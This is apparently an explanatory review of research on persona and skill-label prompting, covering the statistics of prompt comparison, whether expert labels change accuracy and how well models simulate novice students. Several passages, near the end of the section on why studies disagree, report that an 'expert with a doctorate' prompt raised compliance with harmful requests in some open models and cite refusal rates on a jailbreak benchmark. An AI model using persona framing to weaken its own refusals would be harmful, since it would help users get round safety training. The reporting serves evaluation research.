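For 60 losses and 50 gains this is 81/110, or about 0.74, which gives a p-value of about 0.39. This means 110 coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. The p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the split reached 66 to 44. The formula is an approximation, and when few cases change it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this when fewer than 25 cases change.

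McNemar's test measures whether the changes lean one way, so it can't replace the comparison of flips. With 55 losses and 55 gains, the p-value would be 1 even though 110 cases changed. The test works for any outcome with two values. For a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, b would be the number of cases that moved towards the gamble, and c the number that moved away from it.

### How many cases a test needs

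Small differences need large tests. Suppose the true accuracy is 75% with one prompt and 80% with another, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This chance is called the power of the test. If each prompt gets its own set of independent cases, the number needed per prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100

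The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases.

Testing both prompts on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed, because some cases are hard with either prompt and that shared difficulty cancels out. *Maya a1* gives the smallest difference a paired test can reliably detect as about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of cases that change between right and wrong and n is the number of cases. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 690 cases if 22% of them change, and about 310 if 10% change. The invented test of 500 cases could reliably detect a difference of about 5.9 points, and it would have needed about 4,300 cases to detect a 2-point fall.

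These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, and it is easy to overcount by treating fifty paraphrases of one stock problem as fifty cases. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the unit of analysis. Miller reports that the uncertainty for DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, was three times as large once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. Bodner randomly reversed the sign of real effects for whole categories of questions, so that the true average effect was zero. Intervals calculated as if every question were independent still showed an effect 38% to 46% of the time, instead of the correct 5%.

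Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons the randomness of the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so averaging can help a great deal. But repeating the same questions doesn't show whether a result holds for other questions. A thousand runs of the newsvendor problem, for example, would measure a label's effect on that problem very precisely but provide little evidence of how the model would order stock when prices or demand were different.

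### Showing that a label makes little difference

A p-value of 0.39 doesn't show that the novice label has no effect, because the test may have been too small to detect one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this misreading one of the most widespread in the scientific literature. An equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though no test can prove that it is exactly zero.

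The tester first has to decide how small a difference is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the limits at the smallest effect worth caring about. Bodner set them at plus or minus 2 accuracy points, judging that a team would not act on anything smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall larger than the limit and the other to rule out a rise larger than the limit. If both succeed at the 5% level, the two prompts are equivalent for practical purposes. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the limits. With Bodner's limits, persona lines passed the equivalence test on Jev 1.13.

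For the invented test, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 1.4. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes zero, so the label hasn't clearly changed accuracy, but also extends well past a 2-point fall, so the tester can't say that the label makes no practical difference. By Singh's formula, a test in which 22% of cases change needs about 3,400 cases for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 points if the true difference is zero. In a very large test, a label could lower accuracy by a statistically significant 0.5 points and still be equivalent within those limits.

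Researchers have to set the limits before seeing the data. The interval above would fit within limits of 6 points, but choosing 6 after seeing the result would prove little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its limits from the data and rightly claims only to rule out larger effects, not to show equivalence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none came with a limit set in advance.

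Many decisions can also change while accuracy stays equivalent. To conclude that a skill label leaves decisions alone, researchers need a separate limit for the excess flips, such as 1 percentage point, and enough cases to show that the true excess is below it.

### The worst of twelve personas

Robustness needs careful interpretation because it is the lowest of several differences. The lowest of twelve noisy scores will usually be below average even if all twelve personas are harmless.

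Suppose the tester runs the 500 cases with twelve names that have no effect. If two runs of the same prompt differ in correctness on 18% of cases, the accuracy of one run varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The lowest of twelve independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst name will appear to lower accuracy by about 2.2 points on average. With six favourite colours that also have no effect, the average apparent drop is only about 1.7 points, so names would look more harmful than colours merely because the tester tried more of them.

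The simplest remedy is to run the no-persona prompt another twelve times and record the lowest score. If the worst name scores no lower, there is no sign that names matter. At temperature zero the repeat runs would be nearly identical, so it is better to compare against twelve prompts that each replace the persona with a different neutral sentence. Another option is to find the worst name on half the cases and measure its effect on the other half, so that choosing the lowest score doesn't bias the estimate. If the tester calculates a separate p-value for each name, a cautious threshold is 0.05 divided by 12, or about 0.004.

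The worst drops that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, of almost 30 points, are much too large to be chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be.

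## Expert labels on questions with right answers

Most tests of expert labels use exam questions, because a program can mark the replies against an answer key. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in 2025, with 21,575 questions and nine open-weight models from three families: Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 72 billion). All nine models date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones.

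The questions make up 27 tasks. Fourteen are fields of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and seven are branches of competition mathematics. Four come from BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tests, and include logic puzzles and tracking objects that people swap. The last two are GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The researchers used static labels, which stay the same throughout a task ("You are an expert in biology"), and dynamic labels, the broad, focused and niche ones that another model wrote for each question.

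### Small gains from expertise, larger losses from names

Expert labels improved performance or did not significantly change it on 78% to 100% of the 27 tasks, depending on the model and the label. Llama-3.1-70B did best. No dynamic label made it significantly worse on any task, and focused labels improved it on 10 tasks (37%). When its label named a niche, Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on six tasks and better on three.

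The logic puzzle task has only 200 questions, so a 5-point loss there could easily count as no significant change. To estimate average effects, the researchers pooled all the models and tasks in regressions. Focused and niche labels brought significant gains over the no-persona baseline, while broad and static ones did not. Performance also rose slightly with each step up the three ladders:

| Ladder | Gain per step (points) | Steps | Gain from bottom to top, if every step were equal (points) |
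|---|---|---|---|
| Education, uneducated to graduate | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Match between the expert's field and the question | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Specialisation, broad to niche | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The 0.4-point gain for the right field is about what Zheng and colleagues found on older models. The gain from specialisation may come partly from hints in the niche labels. The steps were also uneven, because the graduate persona broke the pattern.

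On individual tasks, the expected order often did not appear. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order for education level on 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. For specialisation, 74% to 88% of tasks showed no significant order. The effect of expert labels varied fairly consistently by subject: they helped or made no difference in history and on questions where a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, but did harm or made no difference in physics and engineering.

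In the worst cases, names and favourite colours lowered performance by almost 30 points. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14%, for Qwen2.5-3B with colours, to 59%, for Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names. Some of these effects are probably due to chance. Even if the names and colours had no real effect, the worst of twelve names would show a significant drop on about 26% of tasks, and the worst of six colours on about 14%, assuming independent, two-sided tests at the 5% level. The 14% for Qwen2.5-3B is therefore no evidence of a problem, but 59% is far too high to be explained by chance alone. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

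### Three attempted remedies

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried three prompts meant to stop irrelevant persona details from making answers worse. The "instruction" prompt adds rules to the persona, telling the model to use any specialist knowledge the persona implies, answer at the persona's level of knowledge, and not let irrelevant attributes affect the answer. With the "refine" prompt, the model first answers without a persona, then revises that answer in the persona's role. The third prompt combines the rules with the revision.

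Across all nine models, these prompts weakened the benefit of expert labels and did not improve robustness. On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, however, they worked as intended, in that irrelevant personas did less damage and expert labels still did no harm overall.

The researchers didn't test why only the largest models benefited. Smaller models may be worse at applying an abstract rule about which attributes are irrelevant. Revision also gives a model the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The refine prompt has several requirements, including keeping the required format and not mentioning the earlier answer. A small model that got the format wrong would lose points even if it knew the answer. Asking the models to revise without any persona would show how much of the damage came from revision alone.

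The remedies, especially those that involved revision, also made the personas less faithful. The paper attributes this to anchoring, meaning that a model tends to stay close to its ordinary answer when that answer is already in the prompt, even if the persona should do worse. This would be a serious fault in a simulated beginner.

### Opposite results on MMLU

Two studies from 2026 tested expert labels on MMLU and reached different conclusions. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) uses twelve personas at three lengths, from a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens. In the main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert personas and 66.3% with the longest.

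Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, told each model that it was an expert in the question's subject and asked it to answer from its professional knowledge. Accuracy barely changed for three of the four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. It went from 75.6% to 75.4% with 4 billion parameters, stayed the same with 8 billion, and went from 82.2% to 82.4% with 14 billion. The largest, with 32 billion, clearly improved, from 84.1% to 85.6%. Llama3-8B gained 0.7 points and Mistral-7B gained 0.1.

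Scores in individual subjects changed more than the averages did, in both directions. With the expert label, Qwen3-4B did better in 27 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse in 26. Qwen3-32B did better in 34 and worse in 14.

Hu and colleagues also report MMLU results for each model, which help explain the disagreement. The two R1 models are small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger one.

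| Model | No persona, default settings | Empty system prompt | Average of all 12 personas | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Most of the twelve personas, such as the storyteller, the critic and the safety monitor, have nothing to do with any given question. On average they lowered scores about as much as the matching persona did, so the stated expertise can't be the main cause of the loss. The baseline also matters, because Llama-3.1-8B comes with a default system prompt that the persona replaces, and emptying the system prompt alone lowered its score by 4.4 points.

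The largest fall in the table is also the least convincing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% on the social sciences without a persona and 21.8% with the persona assigned to that subject, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. None of the twelve personas was a social scientist, so the researchers used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. With the same persona, the model scored 68.0% on the subjects MMLU groups as "Other", only about 6 points below its baseline.

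The drop is more likely to come from a fault in how the model chose its answers than from a general loss of knowledge, which would hardly lower scores by 6 points in one group of subjects and 56 in another. The test compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable as the model's answer, instead of asking it to write a reply. If the persona made the model favour one letter whatever the question, its score would be near 25%, even if it would have written the correct answer in words. Zhuang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they wrote the expert label in Khmer and left the questions in English. Llama3-8B scored 24.9% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, compared with 52.4% when the label was in English.

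### Does playing an expert compete with recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. In their account, models gain knowledge in pretraining and learn to follow instructions in post-training, so a persona should help with tone, format and refusals but hurt accuracy on factual questions.

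Some of the study's results fit this explanation. Longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more than short ones, and Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers consider the most heavily trained to obey system prompts, lost far more accuracy than Mistral-7B, which has no default system prompt. But the study didn't test neutral text of the same length, so the extra length alone may have lowered accuracy. The difference between the models also depends heavily on Llama's score, which includes the suspicious result in the social sciences.

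The paper also uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Another model, here Qwen3-32B, scores the replies from 1 to 10. Expert personas lowered scores in coding by 0.65, in humanities by 0.20 and in mathematics by 0.10. They raised scores in extracting information from text by 0.65, in science and technology by 0.60 and in reasoning by 0.40. The explanation doesn't predict this pattern well, because questions about science surely need facts, and the paper lists reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining. It attributes the gains in science and reasoning to better formatting. With only ten questions per category, the differences may be due to chance. In the paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score falls from 7.40 to 6.75, but the stated uncertainties are 0.58 and 1.0.

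Results from the other studies count against the idea that playing an expert uses up capacity for recall. If it did, the expert label should have lowered MMLU scores in Zhuang and colleagues' tests too, but it mostly left them unchanged or raised them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the label hurt performance in physics and engineering, where many questions need calculation, but not in history, which depends much more on remembered facts. If the label interfered with recall, the pattern should have been nearly the reverse.

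Zhuang and colleagues instead propose that an expert label helps only if the model has an accurate idea of what that expert knows. To test this, they gave Qwen3-4B fuller descriptions of the expert in seven MMLU-Redux subjects where the plain label had lowered its accuracy by 4 to 9 points. The average drop in accuracy was 5.6 points with the plain label, 1.9 with a moderate description and 0.7 with a rich one.

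This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked these subjects because the plain label had done badly on them. Bad results are usually partly bad luck, so almost any other prompt would probably have done better on the same questions. Testing on new questions would have avoided this problem. The fuller descriptions also mention relevant concepts, such as the accounting standards an accountant would apply, and these might help even without a role.

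The researchers also measured how uncertain the models were about the next token at each layer. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the expert label caused large swings in this uncertainty in the later layers. In the 14-billion-parameter version, it caused almost none. The researchers interpret the swings as confusion about the persona, but they could have other causes, and the evidence comes from only three models in one family. The researchers describe it as consistent with the hypothesis rather than direct proof.

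Neither explanation has passed a test that could easily have refuted it. One such test would compare an expert label with a neutral system prompt of equal length, on questions that need only recall and on questions that need only calculation. It would record the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, as well as a written answer. If the label competes with recall, it should make written answers to the recall questions less accurate, while the neutral prompt should not.

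### Using a persona only where it helps

Hu and colleagues built a routing method, called PRISM, that decides for each question whether to use what the model does under a persona. The model produces its own training material in several steps:

1. It writes questions that would suit each of the twelve personas.
2. It answers each question once with the persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
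4. The researchers train a small classifier, the gate, to predict from the question whether the persona's answer would win.
5. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

For each new question, the gate either switches the adapter on or leaves the original model unchanged. With 600 training questions, the gate for Qwen2.5-7B correctly predicted which option would do better 68.8% of the time.

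The overall score, from 0 to 100, is an average across 15 categories covering writing, reasoning, knowledge and safety. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.8 without a persona, 72.2 with the matching persona for each category and 73.5 with PRISM. On Mistral-7B, matching personas lowered the score from 79.9 to 71.4, while PRISM raised it to 81.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.5 without a persona, 64.6 with matching personas and 70.3 with PRISM.

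PRISM kept MMLU accuracy within half a point of the baseline on all five models, but mainly by leaving the adapter off. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the safety prompts. On the two R1 models, the gate left it off for more than 97% of all questions. PRISM also lost some of the benefit of personas. A safety-monitor persona raised Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal rate on harmful requests from 52.9% to 62.0%, but with PRISM the rate stayed at 52.9%. These results support using personas selectively, but they don't show that a persona can add knowledge.

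### Deeper answers, with more broken instructions

Many people who ask a model to act as an expert want advice or a document, which can't be marked against an answer key. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answer 1,140 open questions covering 38 expert roles. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities and was not shown which prompt had produced each one. The "selected role" in the table is a detailed role prompt that software chose to suit the question.

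| Quality | No role | Simple expert label | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Expert depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Average of all six | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

Assigning a role increased depth but reduced clarity by nearly as much, so the average barely changed. Part of the loss of clarity came from the detailed role prompts, which the researchers had designed to encourage professional terminology. But the simple label, which didn't ask for any, produced about half of the loss.

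The effect also depended on the kind of question. On 850 requests for advice, the selected role scored slightly higher than no role (4.403 against 4.376), with the clearest gains in medicine. On 284 requests to explain a concept, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the role scored lower (4.319 against 4.435). People who ask for an explanation usually want a clear one, so the extra caveats and terms are a drawback.

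*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, from November 2026, used newer models and requests from real users. The researchers collected conversations in which someone had given a chatbot a role, then made a second copy of each request without the role. In one pair, the only difference is the phrase "as a data scientist". They added the same rules to both copies, choosing rules a program could check, such as "no commas" or an exact number of sentences. They tested eight models on about 1,340 pairs each, continuing each conversation for up to five turns with a simulated user.

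| Model | Expert depth, 1 to 5 (no persona → persona) | Replies that obeyed every rule (no persona → persona) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 → 2.04 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

The other three models were smaller versions of Qwen3.5 and showed the same pattern as the large one. Depth therefore rose clearly in six of the eight models, while rule-following fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight. The drop in rule-following is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion and remained after the researchers adjusted for reply length.

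In one example, a role led the model to break a rule by making it explain its work. A user asked for a search pattern that finds mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German text, and an added rule banned commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern and passed. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and some notes, remarked that the pattern had no commas, and failed because the added text contained four.

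Part of the gain in depth came from longer replies. Across the Qwen models, the average gain was 0.97 points on the five-point scale, and 0.36 after adjusting for length. Personas also led to slightly more unsupported details, such as invented statistics and institutions. That difference disappeared after the adjustment, but users would still see the extra unsupported details in the longer replies.

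The study doesn't show whether personas make open answers more accurate, because the four models that judged the same 200 pairs disagreed. Qwen3.5 and Gemini rated the persona's replies as slightly more correct, by 0.08 and 0.02 points, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated them as less correct, by 0.07 and 0.15. All four rated the persona's replies higher for depth.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

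A judge can give an answer a higher score because it sounds expert, even when it is worse. Hu and colleagues noticed this while building PRISM, when they had each model score its own answers one at a time. Mistral-7B scored the mathematician persona's answer higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. Yet on MT-Bench, where Qwen3-32B was the judge, the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. One question asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, the model correctly subtracted the single losing outcome and got 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it started counting outcomes and made a mistake. The researchers switched to comparing answers side by side because the model had been giving higher scores to longer, more elaborate ones. ExpertPrompting's win in 2023 may have had a similar cause.

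Prompts called "expert" also vary widely. The safety gain that Hu and colleagues report comes from a persona whose job is to spot harmful requests. The longest version of that persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The persona is close to an instruction to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of expertise in general.

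An informal test posted on an online forum suggests the opposite. Its prompt told six open models to adopt the voice of an expert with a doctorate and to be rigorous. Relative to the baseline, compliance with harmful requests rose by about 40% in the Qwen models and 18% in the Llama models but fell in OpenAI's, and scores on TruthfulQA fell by 12%. Small drops on a science test and a programming test were within the noise. Because the prompt also asks for rigour, the test can't isolate the effect of the word "expert".

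Differences between models explain some of the remaining conflict, but it isn't clear that size is the reason. Zhuang and colleagues found larger gains in larger versions of Qwen3. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that size helped only with labels written for the individual question. Size made no significant difference with their static labels, which resemble the plain subject labels in the Qwen3 tests. Both results could be right, because the two teams used different generations of models.

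The evidence on accuracy also comes from fairly small models. These three teams' tests with an answer key included no model above 72 billion parameters and no leading commercial model. The November study included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no answer key. For plain expert labels on questions with right answers, the best-supported estimate is that accuracy changes by at most about two points in either direction. Larger falls have occurred, but mostly in small models and with prompts or scoring methods that could have lowered accuracy even without the expert label.

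## Whether models can act as novices

Telling a model to act as an expert mostly left its accuracy on exam questions about the same. Acting as a novice is harder, because the model has to perform below its ability and make the kinds of mistakes beginners make.

### Seven models as weak maths students

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested whether models can act as weak students on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. In a preliminary trial, they used a single sentence to describe a student as above or below average in maths, and the outputs were identical for both. They then wrote much fuller descriptions. The weak student is in middle school, makes careless arithmetic errors, second-guesses answers, counts on fingers and gets anxious. The prompt also tells the model to make realistic mistakes and to add a comment wherever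 it shows one of these weaknesses. The strong student's prompt tells the model to make no mistakes.

This is much more than a skill label, because the prompt includes an explicit instruction to give wrong steps. The researchers say they were testing whether models follow such an instruction, not whether the answers resemble a real pupil's. They ran every problem three times on seven models from 2024, all since superseded. The table gives the share of correct answers. "With example" means the prompt also contained one sample answer by a weak student. "After revision" means the model checked whether its first answer suited the student and then rewrote it.

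| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak, with example | Weak, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% | 62.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
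| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The strong student scored within about 3 points of the no-persona baseline on every model, as one would expect if the default character is already a good student. The weak student's scores varied far more between models. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, answered 99% of problems correctly however the researchers prompted it, while GPT-4o's score fell by 18 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 25. According to the paper's introduction, most models lost less than 5%, but its results show this for only three of the seven. The test had only 100 problems, so the small falls for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo may be due to chance.

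So several of these models could give wrong answers when told to. But the study doesn't show how many they should have got wrong, because the prompt gives no target and the researchers didn't compare the results with those of real pupils. Claude's 27% after revision is the largest effect in the table, but it may describe a student much weaker than "below average".

### Right answers in a hesitant voice

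Senthil Kumar and colleagues devised a contrast score to measure changes that accuracy misses. GPT-4o compared the strong and the weak student's replies to the same problem and rated the difference from 1 (none) to 3 (strong). The rating covered both the logic of the solution and behaviour such as confidence or self-doubt. GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters (correlation 0.77).

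o1 scored 2.7, higher than GPT-4o's 2.5, although o1's accuracy hadn't changed. One problem shows how this can happen. Julie has $500, spends 20% of it on clothes and then 25% of the rest on CDs. Playing the weak student, o1 writes that it is scared of mental arithmetic. It takes 10% of 500 and doubles it, halves 400 twice to find a quarter, writes that the result might be wrong, and correctly answers $300. Each step is sound, and halving twice is a good way to find a quarter.

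A high contrast score is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned less well. The score combines the logic of a reply with its manner, and the weak student's prompt included an instruction to name each difficulty in comments, which would make almost any two replies look different.

The researchers also saw models, especially o1, make a mistake and then correct it before the final answer. They suggest that training has taught models to check their work, so they correct deliberate errors as well as real ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it wouldn't explain the Julie answer, which contains no error to correct.

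Extra details in the prompt made the imitation of a weak student even less convincing. When the description also gave the student's race, Claude's accuracy as a weak student rose from 74% to 88–90% before revision, and from 27% to 88–91% after it. The contrast scores barely changed. Claude's accuracy rose by about the same amount for African American, white and Hispanic students, so the added text is a more likely cause than the race it specified. The extra text may have drawn attention away from the request for mistakes. An irrelevant detail, such as a favourite colour, would have been a useful control.

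### Simulated pupils who know too much

Acting as a novice is also easier on a single problem than in a conversation, where a teacher keeps probing. Xu and colleagues (2026) studied competence leakage in 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. GPT-4o played a first-grader learning to add. GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael, a third-grader learning to subtract, and Caleb, a fifth-grader trying to identify an unknown powder.

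Each pupil has a detailed profile. Raphael always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so he thinks that 325 − 74 is 351. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325, the model gave the correct answer, 295, instead of Raphael's 315. In another conversation, the model explained that it had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, which a child who still had the misconception could not have said.

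The researchers call the first kind of slip knowledge leakage and the second, in which the pupil notices or learns something that the profile rules out, metacognition leakage. Knowledge leakage made up 36.5% of the violations in the addition task, 66.9% in the subtraction task and 55.4% in the powder task. Metacognition leakage made up between 8% and 12%. In other errors the pupil was less able than the profile says, as when Raphael couldn't attempt a subtraction that his faulty method handles easily. These percentages don't show how often simulated pupils make such slips in ordinary use, because they are shares of violations and the sample included only conversations in which a human had already found a violation.

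The researchers then presented the teacher's question from leaks by GPT-5.3-chat to the same model again in four ways, three times each. The table shows how often it violated the profile.

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | Unknown powder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the context needed to understand it | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, pasted into the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
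| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model writing the pupil's part afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Four of the five model configurations tested leaked least when the question was asked on its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation the model has to keep up the misconception while responding helpfully to a teacher who is trying to correct it. The old conversations may also contain earlier slips that make new ones more likely, which would fit the lower leak rates when the model wrote the pupil's part afresh. Either way, a test made of isolated questions would understate how often a simulated pupil leaks in conversation.

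More capable models generally leaked less, but this comparison is biased against GPT-5.3-chat because the researchers picked cases it had already failed. A fairer comparison is between GPT-5.5 with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning slightly reduced leaks on isolated questions but increased them in conversations. The model may use some of its reasoning to find the right answer rather than to work out what Raphael would say.

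### Claiming ignorance and acting on knowledge

The obvious way to check whether a model can act as a novice is to ask it, in that role, what it knows. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on three GPT-5.6 and two Gemini 3.5 models. The prompts described a person with little knowledge of a field and added that the person had never heard of a particular item. Two of the models were each asked 96 questions about whether they knew such an item, and neither ever said yes. The prompt had already given the answer, so the models only had to restate it.

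The ratings fit the novice role less well. For each obscure but real item, the researchers had invented a counterpart with a similar-looking name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a source of fibre. All five models then rated the real and invented items from 1 to 7. A person who has never heard of either should rate them about the same. But the personas rated real items with favourable facts behind them 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower than theirs. Familiarity alone would probably have raised the ratings of both kinds of real item, so the lower ratings for chemicals suggest that information the models had about them also had an effect.

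The effect is modest, and the low-knowledge persona does suppress much of the model's knowledge. In a version of the test without the sentence about never having heard of the item, favourable items got an average of 5.51 from an expert persona and 3.89 from the low-knowledge persona, while the invented twins got 3.37. Some of the remaining difference may come from the names, because the real and invented names were imperfectly matched and people might also find a real product's name more appealing. There were no human ratings for comparison. Still, telling a model that its persona knows nothing is clearly not enough to keep its knowledge out of its ratings.

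### What the newest models can and can't do

By October 2026, the best models could keep up many persona traits without a reminder. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 model configurations long profiles of invented people, then set them everyday tasks that never mention the trait under test. For example, a model playing a vegan has to order a meal, and a program checks the order for animal products. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the 2,460 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%.

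Most of the traits are interests, habits and values, such as being vegan, which don't involve any loss of ability. Expertise is one of the smallest categories, with as few as 22 scored attempts per model. The typical model passed all the expertise tasks set as a survey, but only 70% to 75% of those set as a chat, a website or a desktop program. This drop is consistent with what happened to the simulated pupils in conversation, but each figure is based on only a handful of tasks.

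The survey was also a poor guide to other traits. Six OpenAI models faced 140 scenarios in each of the four settings, and the share that a model passed in all four ranged from 37.9% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra). Astra passed 119 scenarios as a survey and 120 as a chat, but 27 scenarios changed between pass and fail. Some of these changes are surely ordinary variation, because when the researchers reran two related models on identical tasks, the outcome changed in 8% to 26% of cases.

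Huang and colleagues call competence leakage "capability intrusion". Their example is a primary-school persona who solves a problem with formal algebra, but they don't report how often this happens. They think such a model reasons well but can't hold back an ability that post-training has rewarded. The benchmark therefore shows that recent models can act on a stated taste, but it doesn't establish how well they can act on a stated lack of skill.

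An earlier experiment, *Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025), compared how personas affect models' preferences and their maths scores. It gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the personas of 15 people from different social and economic backgrounds. On 16 questions about preferences, such as how to spend a windfall or choose a college, the answers differed moderately by background, with average effect sizes between 0.52 and 0.58. On 28 maths questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, GPT-5 and Gemini scored 100% as every persona. Claude scored 95.0% as people from poor backgrounds and 91.1% as people from rich ones, the reverse of the usual pattern among American students. A larger run with 45 personas and 54 questions confirmed the reversal.

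Even in the written solutions, the persona's background explained only 0.04% of the variation in GPT-5's reasoning and 0.43% in Claude's. Suresh concludes that models drop a persona when a question has a right answer. The results fit this conclusion, but a poor background doesn't imply a lack of skill. Many poor students would get every question right, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model failed to play any single persona. The questions were also too easy for two of the models, which left no room for a high-status persona to do better.

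### Errors in the wrong places

When a model does make mistakes, they may not be the ones a novice would make. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that a model told to act as a student may solve the problem anyway or insert an error at a step where the learner would not fail. The sample answer that Senthil Kumar and colleagues gave their models illustrates the second problem. A student has 250 lychees, and the family eats three fifths of them. The weak student correctly plans to find one fifth, multiply by three and subtract, but carelessly works out 250 ÷ 5 as 55 and answers 85 instead of 100. Someone who finds fractions hard would more likely be unsure what to do with the three fifths.

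In its solution to the Julie problem, Claude first calculates a quarter of 400 as 50, notes in a comment that the figure should be 100, and then subtracts 50 anyway to reach a wrong answer of $350. The model has put a mistake into a solution it knows how to complete, rather than failing to see the solution.

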